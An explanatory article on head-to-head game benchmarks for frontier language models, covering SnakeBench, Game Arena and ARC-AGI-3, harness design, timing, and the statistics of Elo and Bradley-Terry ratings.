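# Simple arcade games as head-to-head benchmarks for frontier language models

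## What a head-to-head game benchmark is and how it works

A head-to-head game benchmark ranks AI models by the results of matches they play against each other. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text (and usually images) and write text in reply. Their makers did not build them to play Snake or Street Fighter, but since 2024 researchers and hobbyists have had them play these games, mostly to compare frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

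In a two-player version of Snake, each player steers a snake one square at a time on a ten-by-ten board. Apples make the snake longer, and a snake that runs into a wall or a body loses. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, ran a game of this kind with 50 models under the name SnakeBench. A round begins when software called the harness writes out the position as text. One such message, in the blog post *Snakebench* (2025), gives a board that runs from (0,0) at the bottom left to (9,9) at the top right, with apples at (9,6), (0,2), (5,9), (1,7) and (9,7) and the model's own snake at (5,1). The model has to answer up, down, left or right. The nearest apple, at (0,2), is six moves away, and moving left to (4,1) would bring the snake one step closer.

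The other model gets the same board and must also choose a move. Suppose its snake's head is at (5,3). If it goes down while the first snake goes up, both heads arrive at (5,2) and collide. Neither model could have predicted this with certainty, because the harness collects both answers before it moves either snake. The harness then moves both snakes, checks for collisions and eaten apples, and writes out the new position. This repeats until one model loses.

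### The parts of a match

Other games have the same parts as that round of Snake, and a benchmark's designers have to choose each one. The rules fix what a move does and when the match is over. The observation is what the model receives before it moves, and it need not be text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024) gave models the position in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 by 15 board) as a list, an illustration or an image. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) gave models only the raw screen and a description of the objectives and controls for 1990s video games such as *Doom II*.

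The action set is the list of moves a player may choose from, and the harness is the software that describes the game, reads the reply and carries out the move. Before every move, Topsakal and colleagues sent the model a message that included a description of the game, the board format, the current position, the model's role, the reply format, the definition of an invalid move and the number of invalid moves left before disqualification. If the last move had been invalid, the message also included the reason.

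Benchmarks differ considerably in how they handle a bad reply, which is probably the least visible of these choices. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. In chess, a model that proposes an illegal move is told only that the move was invalid. It gets three retries and loses the game if the fourth attempt also fails. In poker, the penalty is much smaller, because after a second illegal action in a row the harness checks or folds on the model's behalf. The same mistake can therefore lose a whole game of chess but only a single hand of poker, and a table of wins alone does not separate bad play from bad formatting.

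The opponent may be another model or a baseline, which is a fixed player such as a program that moves at random. A baseline can have weaknesses for a model to exploit, but it doesn't adapt to exploit the model's weaknesses. The score depends on who won and sometimes on extras such as apples eaten. A formula usually converts many results into an Elo rating for each player. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how a match between them will go.

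The last part is the replay, the saved record of positions, replies and moves. Researchers can use it to study what the final score doesn't show. Gemini 3 Pro usually won the chess games that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues recorded. When they analyzed those games with the chess program Stockfish, they found that the models were roughly level in the opening and that differences emerged in the middle of the game. Illegal moves were also more common late in the game.

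### Turn-based, real-time and paused play

The clock determines what happens in the game while a model is still writing its answer. In a turn-based game, play pauses until the model moves. Chess and poker work this way, and Game Arena allowed up to 60 minutes for each action. The Snake described above is also turn-based, although in the arcade original the snake moves on its own. ARC Prize presents its version as a test of "real-time decision-making", but an OpenAI model wrote the program in response to a request for turns "instead of an automatic timer".

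In real-time play, the game continues while the model thinks. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the time an action takes effect as t + Δt, where t is the time of the observation and Δt is the delay. In real-time play, the delay is the model's latency, which includes both its computing time and the time added by its provider's servers. The models in their arcade-style games averaged 2.9 to 11.1 seconds between actions, compared with 0.87 seconds for human players. At 60 frames a second, 2.9 seconds is 174 frames. Zhang and colleagues saw that, because of this latency, the situation a model was reacting to had passed by the time it returned its move.

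In paused play, the harness freezes the game until the model answers, so Δt is zero. Zhang and colleagues say that this effectively makes the game turn-based, which is right as far as thinking time goes, but the designer still has to choose how long the game runs between decisions. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of real-time tasks for AI agents, the paused version of a minigame runs for a window of between 80 and 800 milliseconds, depending on the minigame. The model then gets three to six frames from that window, and the clock stops on the last of them until the action executes. A falling block falls ten times as far in the longest window as in the shortest, so two paused games can place quite different demands on a model even though there is no penalty for slow thinking in either.

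### How a match differs from an exam

Most published scores for language models come from static tests, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as a mathematics exam. A wrong answer in an exam doesn't change the next question, but each move in a match changes the position the model faces next, so errors carry forward. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,000 positions from human games, and counted a mistake when the move cut the expected win rate by a tenth or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake 89% of the time. Even so, if every move of a 40-move game carried the same independent risk, the model would get through without a mistake in only about one game in a hundred (0.89 to the power of 40 is 0.0095). This figure is only an illustration, because real positions are not independent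 and the opponent makes mistakes too.

A head-to-head match doesn't get easier as models improve, as long as their opponents improve too. A static test has a maximum score, and models can get close to it. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which leaves only two points to distinguish it from a better model. Making a test interactive isn't enough to keep it hard, since the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the model acts and the environment responds. In a simple game, even improving opponents help only up to a point, because two perfect players of a game like tic-tac-toe will always draw.

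A head-to-head game benchmark also doesn't need an answer key. The rules of Snake determine who lost, so the benchmark needs neither a list of best moves nor a human or AI judge, who might prefer the longer or more flattering reply. Answer keys do exist for some games, but the scoring doesn't use them. Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku are solved, meaning that the result of perfect play is known from any position, and the best chess programs are close enough to perfect that researchers treat their evaluations as the truth.

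A model may also have memorised parts of the game. Contamination, the presence of test questions or known strategies in a model's training data, is harder to rule out in chess than in a newly invented game. In Game Arena the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a version in which every game starts from one of 20 popular openings. The overall ranking came out much the same, so memorised knowledge of the Sicilian does not seem to explain the differences between the models.

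### Why the games have so few moves

Snake offers four moves. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models, uses six games that each offer between two and seventeen. An Atari joystick allows eighteen, because it has three positions on each of two axes and a button that is either pressed or not.

Limiting each reply to one of four moves makes the harness easy to write. The program only has to find one of four words in the reply, and a few lines of code can check whether the move is legal. It is also easy to calculate how well a player would do by chance. A one-square snake in the corner of the board dies on two of its four moves, so a random player survives that round half the time if the other snake stays away. A model that survives no more often than that has shown no skill.

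Other simple strategies are worth checking besides random play. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) also tested agents that repeat a single action for a whole Atari game. In *Asterix*, the best of these scored 650 points, against 288 for random play and 620 for a human beginner. In *Tennis*, doing nothing beat every learning agent, because a player who doesn't serve loses no points. When a game has few actions, it is easy to test all such strategies, and a score means more if it beats them.

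A game with few moves can still be complex. Two snakes with four moves each have 16 joint moves per round, which gives 16 to the power of 10, or about a trillion, sequences over ten rounds, before subtracting those in which a snake dies early. But these games leave many abilities untested, because a model that only answers with moves such as "left" does not have to explain itself, persuade anyone, use a tool or decide what is worth doing. The choice of game narrows the test further. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* that *Street Fighter* demands much quicker reactions than poker and much less reasoning.

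The harness can also narrow the test by listing the legal moves. ARC Prize considered doing this for Snake but decided against it because it believed more built-in help would make the game a weaker test of the model's own ability to reason and navigate. Game Arena's chess harness doesn't list the legal moves either.

### From Atari to public arenas

Games were used to test AI long before language models could play them. Chess programs competed for decades before Deep Blue became the first to defeat a world champion. The Arcade Learning Environment then provided a common benchmark by connecting learning programs to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. It was built for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the points it scores. Bellemare and colleagues gave each agent 5,000 practice games per title and then scored it on 500 more. The agents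 acted twelve times per second of play and beat the simple baselines in 40 of 55 games. The same paper also tested planning programs, which took around 15 seconds to choose each action. The emulator waited while they did, so the practice of pausing a game for the player to compute a move is at least as old as this benchmark.

By 2017, most reinforcement learning papers reported results on these games, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the games were attractive partly because an independent party had made them, so researchers could not shape them to suit their own methods. Today's arenas have partly lost this independence, since their organisers often write both the game and the harness.

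The general language models that arrived in 2023 did not get the 5,000 practice games. They had to play from a written description of the rules and whatever they had picked up in training. On a scale where a human scores 1, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors against a scripted opponent and 0.26 in Crafter, a survival game that requires long plans.

Later benchmarks had models play each other. GTBench (2024) used ten competitive games, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes its finding that the models failed at games with full information and no luck but were competitive in games involving chance. Luck narrows the gap between good and bad play, so the second result may be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. In July 2024, Topsakal and colleagues published the results of 2,310 matches among seven models and a random player, with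 a public leaderboard that accepted results from outsiders.

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess exhibition between eight models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that poker and Werewolf were being added. The models ranked differently depending on the game. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won.

These contests are not meant to find the best player. In chess, that is already settled. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the Google post that launched Game Arena, acknowledges that specialised programs such as Stockfish would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". The gap remained in October 2026. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 2071. Stockfish reached 2085 when they limited it to 100 positions per move and 2838 when they allowed 3,000, and Kelly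 puts its normal speed at millions of positions a second.

They also joined a small language model to a chess network and trained the pair on chess. The combined system, with about a thousandth of the parameters, reached a rating of 2697, well above every frontier model they tested. It would rank ahead of Gemini in a contest for the best player, but the people who run these arenas want to compare models at a game that, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, nobody specially trained them to play.

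## Snake with four moves: SnakeBench

ARC Prize published SnakeBench on February 14, 2025, as a side project. ARC Prize's main benchmark at the time used static puzzles, in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In Snake, the grid changes after every answer, and another player also changes it. Fifty models, from small ones such as Claude Haiku up to OpenAI's o3-mini, played about 2,800 games, or roughly 112 per model.

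### What the models were given

Each message gave the position both as a list of coordinates for the apples and snakes and as a text drawing of the board, with a dot for an empty square, an A for an apple and a number for each snake's head. The harness also provided the directions of the coordinate axes, the rules and the goal, which was to have the most points by the end, with one point per apple. The model could write out its reasoning before ending its reply with one of the four directions.

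The message also included the model's own explanation of its previous move. ARC Prize added this because models lost focus over long sequences of moves. In the example in *Snakebench*, the model had been at (6,1) one round earlier, with its opponent at (7,0). It went left, toward the apple at (0,2), partly because going right would have brought it closer to the other snake. The opponent moved up to (7,1) in the same round, the square to the model's right, so going left avoided a head-on collision. The explanation also seems to suggest that going right or down could take the snake off the board, although both squares are on it. The harness copied the whole explanation into the next message, including the opponent's old position.

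The software's documentation, *LLM Snake Arena* by gkamradt (Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president), gives the remaining rules. The game ends when one snake remains or after a maximum number of rounds. If a model's reply is unclear, the harness picks a random valid move, so a badly formatted answer doesn't necessarily lose the game.

These rules don't quite fit the stated goal. A snake that crashes loses at once, however many apples it has eaten, so apples mattered mainly in games that ran to the round limit. Each apple also makes the snake longer, which gives it more body to run into. A model that took the instruction to collect points literally may have taken risks that its rating didn't reward.

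### What happened

The top of the table in February 2025 looked like this. The last two columns are calculated from ARC Prize's totals.

| Model | Elo | Wins–losses–ties | Games won | Apples per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1825 | 155–21–21 | 79% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1801 | 86–18–7 | 77% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1731 | 70–30–10 | 64% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1689 | 133–44–15 | 69% | 2.2 |
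| Llama 3 70B | 1681 | 63–37–10 | 57% | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 1672 | 119–56–17 | 62% | 2.2 |

Together o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 241 of their 308 games, or 78%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. ARC Prize concluded that reasoning models were "in a league of their own", which is true of these two but not of o1-mini, a reasoning model that came sixth, behind two Llama models with no such training. The gap between o1-mini and Llama 3 70B is only nine points, far too small after 110 to 200 games each to show that Llama was better. Even so, o1-mini's result doesn't fit the idea that reasoning training decides the game.

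Llama 3 70B ate about half as many apples per game as models with nearly the same rating. The most likely explanation is that staying alive was enough to beat most opponents. A hand-written bot that avoids collisions and ignores apples would have been a useful baseline, because it would win whenever its opponent crashed before the round limit.

Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Haiku usually died within a few turns and rarely ate more than one apple. ARC Prize found that most models misread the board and lost track of their own snake, moving in the wrong direction or running into their own tail. It saw enough spatial reasoning for anything like strategy, such as steering around an obstacle to reach an apple, only in GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and o3-mini.

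ARC Prize attributes these errors to the text format, because a model receives the board as a sequence of tokens rather than a two-dimensional picture. In the drawing, neighboring squares in a row are two characters apart, but a square and the one directly above it are 22 characters apart, which could make the board hard to read. The numbering may add to the confusion. SnakeBench counts rows from the bottom, so going up increases y, while in most computer graphics row 0 is at the top and going up decreases y. A model that uses the more common convention will steer away from the apple it is trying to reach, or into a wall. The numbering explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by flipping the numbering and playing the same models again.

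The order below the top two was not very stable. Two days after the launch, *AGI as the Best Gamer* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) listed the top three as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't in the top six above. Some of Google's models hit request limits and left many games unfinished. Sawtell-Rickson also observed that the ranking agreed fairly well with other benchmarks. This is some evidence that SnakeBench measures general ability, but the closer the agreement, the less SnakeBench adds to those benchmarks.

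### One move by DeepSeek-R1

ARC Prize published DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for a single move. Both snakes were still just heads, R1's at (3,4) and the other at (1,5). The apples were at (4,2), (3,3), (7,8), (0,9) and (7,0).

R1 restated the position, then compared its head's location with the apples' and found one directly below, at (3,3), so moving down would score a point. It then checked whether the move was safe and concluded that eating the apple would add a body segment to the snake's next position, but that there was nothing to run into yet. It found that up led to an empty square, while left and right were safe but had no apple. It checked the other snake twice and concluded that it was not in the way. It answered DOWN.

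R1's answer is right because the other snake was four moves from (3,3) and couldn't have arrived in the same round. R1's own reason, that (1,5) was not in its path, is weaker because a snake that is out of the way now can still reach the same square at the same time.

A few lines of code would also have chosen DOWN, by moving toward the nearest apple unless something was in the way. R1 was better than most of its opponents at making these checks correctly turn after turn, in a game where one mistake is fatal. SnakeBench let it take as long as it needed, whereas some later experiments with single-player Snake penalize slow thinking.

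### What an opponent adds

In single-player Snake, a model can tell from the board whether its next move is safe, but with two snakes it sometimes can't, because neither model sees the other's move before choosing its own. Suppose the heads are at (4,5) and (6,5), with an apple between them at (5,5). If only one snake goes for the apple, it gains. If both do, they collide.

To work out what a good player would do, suppose that taking the apple alone is worth 1, yielding 0 and colliding −c. These numbers are illustrative, because SnakeBench doesn't assign values to outcomes this way.

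| | Other snake goes | Other snake yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Go for the apple** | −c | 1 |
| **Yield** | 0 | 0 |

If the other snake always goes, it's best to yield, and if it always yields, it's best to go. Two snakes that both follow the same fixed rule will therefore either collide every time or leave the apple every time. The symmetric solution is to choose at random, with a probability that leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Call the probability that the other snake goes p. Going for the apple is then worth

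(1 − p) × 1 − p × c

on average, and yielding is worth 0. If going were worth more than 0, the other player would want to go every time, and if it were worth less, never. Neither player has a reason to change only when the two options are worth the same, which gives 1 − p − pc = 0, or p = 1/(1 + c).

When c is 4, each snake goes for the apple 20% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. They collide in 4% of cases, one of them gets the apple in 32%, and both hold back in the remaining 64%, leaving the apple where it is. The average payoff is 0, the same as for a snake that never competes for an apple.

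A player can do better if it can tell whether its opponent is timid or reckless. Against a snake that goes only 10% of the time, going is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Against one that goes half the time, it is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Only a test with an opponent can reward this skill, but SnakeBench made it difficult to use because the message gave the other snake's current position but not its earlier moves. To keep track of the fact that its opponent had backed down twice, a model would have had to write this into its explanation and copy it forward every round.

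How much a snake loses in a collision also depends on how it compares with its opponent. Sawtell-Rickson describes a game that ended in a very quick draw because neither model predicted that the other would move into its path. Rating systems usually count a draw as half a win. Two equally good snakes already expect half a win each on average, so by that measure a collision loses them nothing, the penalty c is close to 0, and the formula has both of them going for the apple nearly every time. A snake that is clearly winning loses much of its expected score in the same collision. A strong player should therefore avoid contested squares against a weak one, and the weak player should seek them out. Probably none of the 50 models reasoned this way, since many of them couldn't keep track of where their own snake's head was.

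### How much help the prompt gave

A list of legal moves would have prevented many of the early deaths, but ARC Prize worried that such help would weaken the test. That worry is better founded in Snake than in a game like chess, where a player given the legal moves must still find a good one. In Snake, the list would mostly leave out moves that kill the snake. Avoiding those moves decided most games, so the harness would have handled the most important part of the game for the model.

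An obvious objection is that the prompt made the game easier. It listed the coordinates of every apple and snake, so a model could subtract one pair of numbers from another, as R1 more or less did, instead of reading the drawing. The harness also explained how each direction changes the coordinates and gave the model a memory. ARC Prize acknowledged that models needed all of this to play well, and described that need as a sign of their limitations.

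Both positions are reasonable, but they leave it unclear whether a win in SnakeBench measured spatial reasoning, arithmetic with coordinates, or just the habit of checking before answering. ARC Prize thought the long prompt was a key reason reasoning models did so much better, because they work through many details without being told to. A shorter prompt might therefore have produced a different ranking. Running the same models with only the drawing, and again with only the coordinates, would have separated some of these explanations.

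Botais, a later Snake contest that its creator presented in *Show HN*, avoids the prompt problem by giving frontier models the rules once and having them write a JavaScript program that steers the snake at every tick.

### From Snake to ARC-AGI-3

When SnakeBench came out, ARC Prize wrote that toy prototypes like it were helping to shape the third version of its puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which it announced in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of original games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. Like SnakeBench, the games are turn-based and have few actions (at most five keys, an undo and a click on a square), so the difficulty lies in their logic rather than their controls.

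ARC-AGI-3 gives the model no instructions. The model has to find out by trying things what the keys do and what counts as winning, so the objection that the prompt explains too much doesn't apply. The designers also avoided resemblance to existing games, whereas Snake will be in any model's training data. But each model plays alone, without a rival, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Thinking doesn't count as an action. To make sure that luck isn't enough to win, an automatic check plays each game at random for up to a million steps, and random play is allowed to beat only the introductory level.

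Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In May 2026, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why the scores were so low. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model was right about what an action did but wrong about the game as a whole. This is a more advanced mistake than those in SnakeBench, where many models got their own position wrong.

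The scores then rose quickly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same gap in the results that the foundation released on December 4.

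| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In SnakeBench, passing on the last explanation was a small fix for models that lost track of what they were doing. In ARC-AGI-3, what the harness passes on can matter more than the model's reasoning effort. TNW points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept its earlier reasoning.

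An agent's developer can supply its memory instead of the model's provider. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent that runs an open model offline on a single graphics card and writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That score isn't directly comparable with those in the table because the competition has its own limits on time and hardware.

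The models in the SnakeBench table are now far behind the frontier, and ARC-AGI-3 is a better guide to how current models would handle the board. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the state of each game, wrote the rules as logical statements and planned with them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A model that can do this in an unfamiliar game is very unlikely to lose track of its snake's head on a ten-by-ten board with the coordinates written out, so the blunders that decided most games in 2025 would probably be rare in a match between today's best models.

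Such a match would depend much more on contested squares and trapping the other snake. ARC-AGI-3 is little help in predicting the winner, because its games are deterministic and have no other player choosing a move at the same time.

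## Turning match results into a ranking

SnakeBench rated o3-mini at 1825 and o1-mini at 1672. Only the 153-point gap matters for predicting matches between them, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction the same.

### From a rating gap to a prediction

Suppose each player has a strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A player with three times its opponent's strength then wins three games out of four. An Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 × log10(s), which means that s = 10^(R/400). Putting this into the first formula and dividing the top and bottom by 10^(R_A/400) gives A's expected score:

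E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. For o3-mini against o1-mini, the exponent is (1672 − 1825)/400, or about −0.38. Ten to that power is 0.414, so o3-mini's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.414), or about 71%.

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human chess players, then corrects the ratings after every game:

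new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), and K sets how far one game can move a rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) notes that setting K to 16 or 32 gives Elo's original updates. With K at 32, o3-mini would gain 9 points by beating o1-mini and lose 23 by losing to it, and o1-mini's rating would move by the same amount in the opposite direction. If o3-mini wins 71% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average, so its rating stops drifting.

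### Fitting all the games at once

When ratings are updated after each game, the order of the games affects the result. Suppose two new players start at 1500, play each other twice and win one game each. The player who won first ends at 1498.5 and the other at 1501.5, even though their records are identical. This makes some sense for people, because their recent games are better evidence of their current form, but the skill of a language model with fixed weights doesn't change between games. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, had 20 models play five board games and dealt with the problem by running each tournament three times in a random order and averaging the ratings.

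A Bradley-Terry fit does not depend on the order of the games. It uses the same formula as Elo for the chance of winning, but finds the strengths that make the full record of results most probable. A program can start with equal strengths, multiply each player's strength by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins, and repeat until the strengths stop changing. Each player's predicted wins then equal its actual wins. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya et al., 2025), a set of seven games for language models, uses Bradley-Terry instead of Elo because a model's skill does not change while its weights stay the same.

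Suppose A beats B in seven games out of ten, and B beats C in seven out of ten. The fitted strengths are in the ratio 49 to 21 to 9, so the fit predicts that A would beat C in 49/(49 + 9), or 84%, of games, even though A and C have never played. This is useful when there are too many pairs to test properly, but it assumes that a player who beats B will also be good at beating C because B beats C.

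Bradley-Terry also cannot give a finite rating to a player who wins every game, because raising the rating always makes that record more probable. Organisers usually add a small penalty for extreme ratings, so an undefeated model's rating depends partly on the size of that penalty.

### How many games a ranking needs

If one model wins 55% of its games against another, which corresponds to a gap of 35 Elo points, it takes at least 385 games to distinguish that result from an even match at 95% confidence. Between equal models, the share of wins in n games would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%, so 1.96 × 0.5/√n can be at most 0.05, which requires n to be at least 385.

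Even with 385 games, the better model would pass this test only about half the time, because its observed share will fall below 55% as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the requirement becomes

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)²

or about 780 games. (The 0.84 comes from the 80%, and 0.497 is the standard deviation of a single game when the chance of winning is 55%.) Large differences need far fewer games. The same calculation gives only about 43 for the predicted 71% between o3-mini and o1-mini.

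Most arenas play far fewer than 780 games per pair. SnakeBench's 2,800 games average 2.3 for each of its 1,225 pairs, so its ratings depend almost entirely on comparisons through shared opponents. When Game Arena launched in 2025, Google promised over a hundred matches per pair. The chess results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published in 2026 used 40. With 40 games, a score has to reach about 65% to be distinguishable from an even match.

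Shared opponents help rank models, but not precisely enough to separate close rivals. Gemini 3 Pro's chess rating was 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash's was 1297, with 95% intervals about 200 points wide. In the version with varied openings, Flash led by 10 points. It would be more accurate to call the two models tied for first place.

Playing every pair equally often also wastes games on lopsided matches. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes the scheduler that Game Arena now uses to avoid this. Every few minutes, it refits the ratings and calculates a confidence level for which model in each pair is better. A pair keeps its full quota of games up to 95% confidence, and above that the quota shrinks toward zero. At 98%, for example, a quota of 100 falls to 78. Pairs of models rated within 40 points of each other used 96% of their quota, compared with 16% for pairs at least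 500 points apart.

In a test on an earlier chess tournament of 6,120 games, in which every pair had played in full, the scheduler needed 1,462 games and found the same top five every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly did so in only 55% of runs. The quotas (20 games in each seating order for most games, 100 for poker) are practical choices that don't come from a calculation like the one above.

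### What can mislead

A model's raw win rate depends on which opponents it played. Winning 80% of games against opponents rated 300 points lower is slightly worse than the 85% the Elo formula predicts, while winning 55% against equals is better than expected. Elo and Bradley-Terry both correct for this, but if two groups of models never meet, no calculation can show how the groups compare. The simplest remedy is a balanced schedule in which every model plays every other. This is hard to keep up when companies retire old models. Game Arena retired six in October 2026, and 293 of its 6,972 combinations of two models and a game will never be played.

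A player's starting position can affect the result more than skill does. In Connect Four, the first player wins with perfect play. In Dark Hex, a connection game where each player's stones are hidden from the other, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, the rate the formula predicts for a player rated 82 points higher. Organisers can cancel this advantage by playing each game twice with the sides swapped and the same seed, the number that determines the random parts of a game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did this in poker, where each pair of models played 10,000 deals and then replayed them with their cards swapped. Organisers can also change the rules to make the sides more even. In Werewolf, where most players are villagers trying to identify the hidden werewolves, the villagers won 73% of test games under the standard rules and 57% after several changes, including a ban on protecting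 the same player two nights in a row.

Counting a tie as half a win gives the same score to a pair that draws every game and a pair that splits its games evenly, although the first pair may be playing perfectly and the second recklessly. Wins by forfeit can also mislead. In *ZeroSumEval*'s MathQuiz, a "teacher" model has to write a question with a given answer and then solve it without seeing that answer. The "student" wins if it solves the question or if the teacher fails to produce a valid one. Khan and colleagues found that students answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games, so a student's rating could rise because its opponents write bad questions. Publishing wins, ties, losses and forfeits separately solves most of this. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* goes further, using about 38,000 matches across 30 games to estimate separately how reliably each model avoids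 timeouts and invalid moves and how well it does in games that finish properly.

The sample sizes above are also correct only if the games are independent. If two models play nearly the same game every time, forty games contain little more information than one. For groups of m related games, a standard correction is to divide the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a group, to get the effective number. With 400 games in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 83. Varying the seeds and starting positions reduces the correlation, and analysts can allow for the rest by treating each group as a unit. In poker, models played in sessions of 100 hands and could remember earlier hands, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole sessions.

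Game Arena's scheduler counted each match between two teams of two as four separate results, one for each pair of opposing players, so its judgements reached high confidence after too few matches. In a simulation of the word game by Plomecka and colleagues, counting each match once reduced the share of confident judgements that were wrong from 1.7% to 0.3%.

Ratings only compare players with each other, so they cannot show whether the whole field has improved. If every model became twice as strong, the ratios used to predict results would stay the same, and so would the ratings. Including baseline opponents that don't change solves this problem. StarSkirmish, a contest in which models write programs to play StarCraft, anchors its scale to bots written by people. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play Stockfish at several skill levels, although the resulting estimates are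 unreliable for models much weaker or stronger than those levels.

Old models can also serve as baselines. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed when they add new ones. This prevents the scale from drifting as a whole, but individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 between the first release and November 2026, but the organisers had added 16 new opponents and replayed some of the original models with an updated harness, so the drop doesn't mean it got worse at the games.

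### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Even a perfectly balanced schedule with millions of games can produce a misleading ranking. Suppose three models have the following win rates, where each entry is the row player's win rate against the column player.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **B** | 20% | – | 80% | 50% |
| **C** | 80% | 20% | – | 50% |

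Elo and Bradley-Terry both give the three models the same rating and predict 50% for every match. Each prediction is off by 30 percentage points, and playing more games won't reduce the error. A knockout tournament would be worse because it would pick a winner based largely on which model skips the first round. If A plays B and the winner meets C, C wins the tournament 68% of the time. A or B would win just as often if it skipped the first round instead.

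Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among three real Go programs, two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. The version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two more numbers per player, to describe which opponents it does unusually well or badly against, was enough to predict all three correctly.

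It is less clear how common such loops are among language models. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 93 in Gomoku, 79 in tic-tac-toe and 8 in chess, and took them as a sign that the models' play is unstable. But each pair met only once per tournament. If every game were a coin flip with no draws, 20 players would produce about 285 three-player loops, since a quarter of the 1,140 possible trios would form one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no loops among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two loops each. Many reported loops probably result from playing too few games.

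A single number can hide important differences even without a loop. GPT-5 mini lost far more money at poker than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings, but it won so much from the weak players that it made the third-highest profit.

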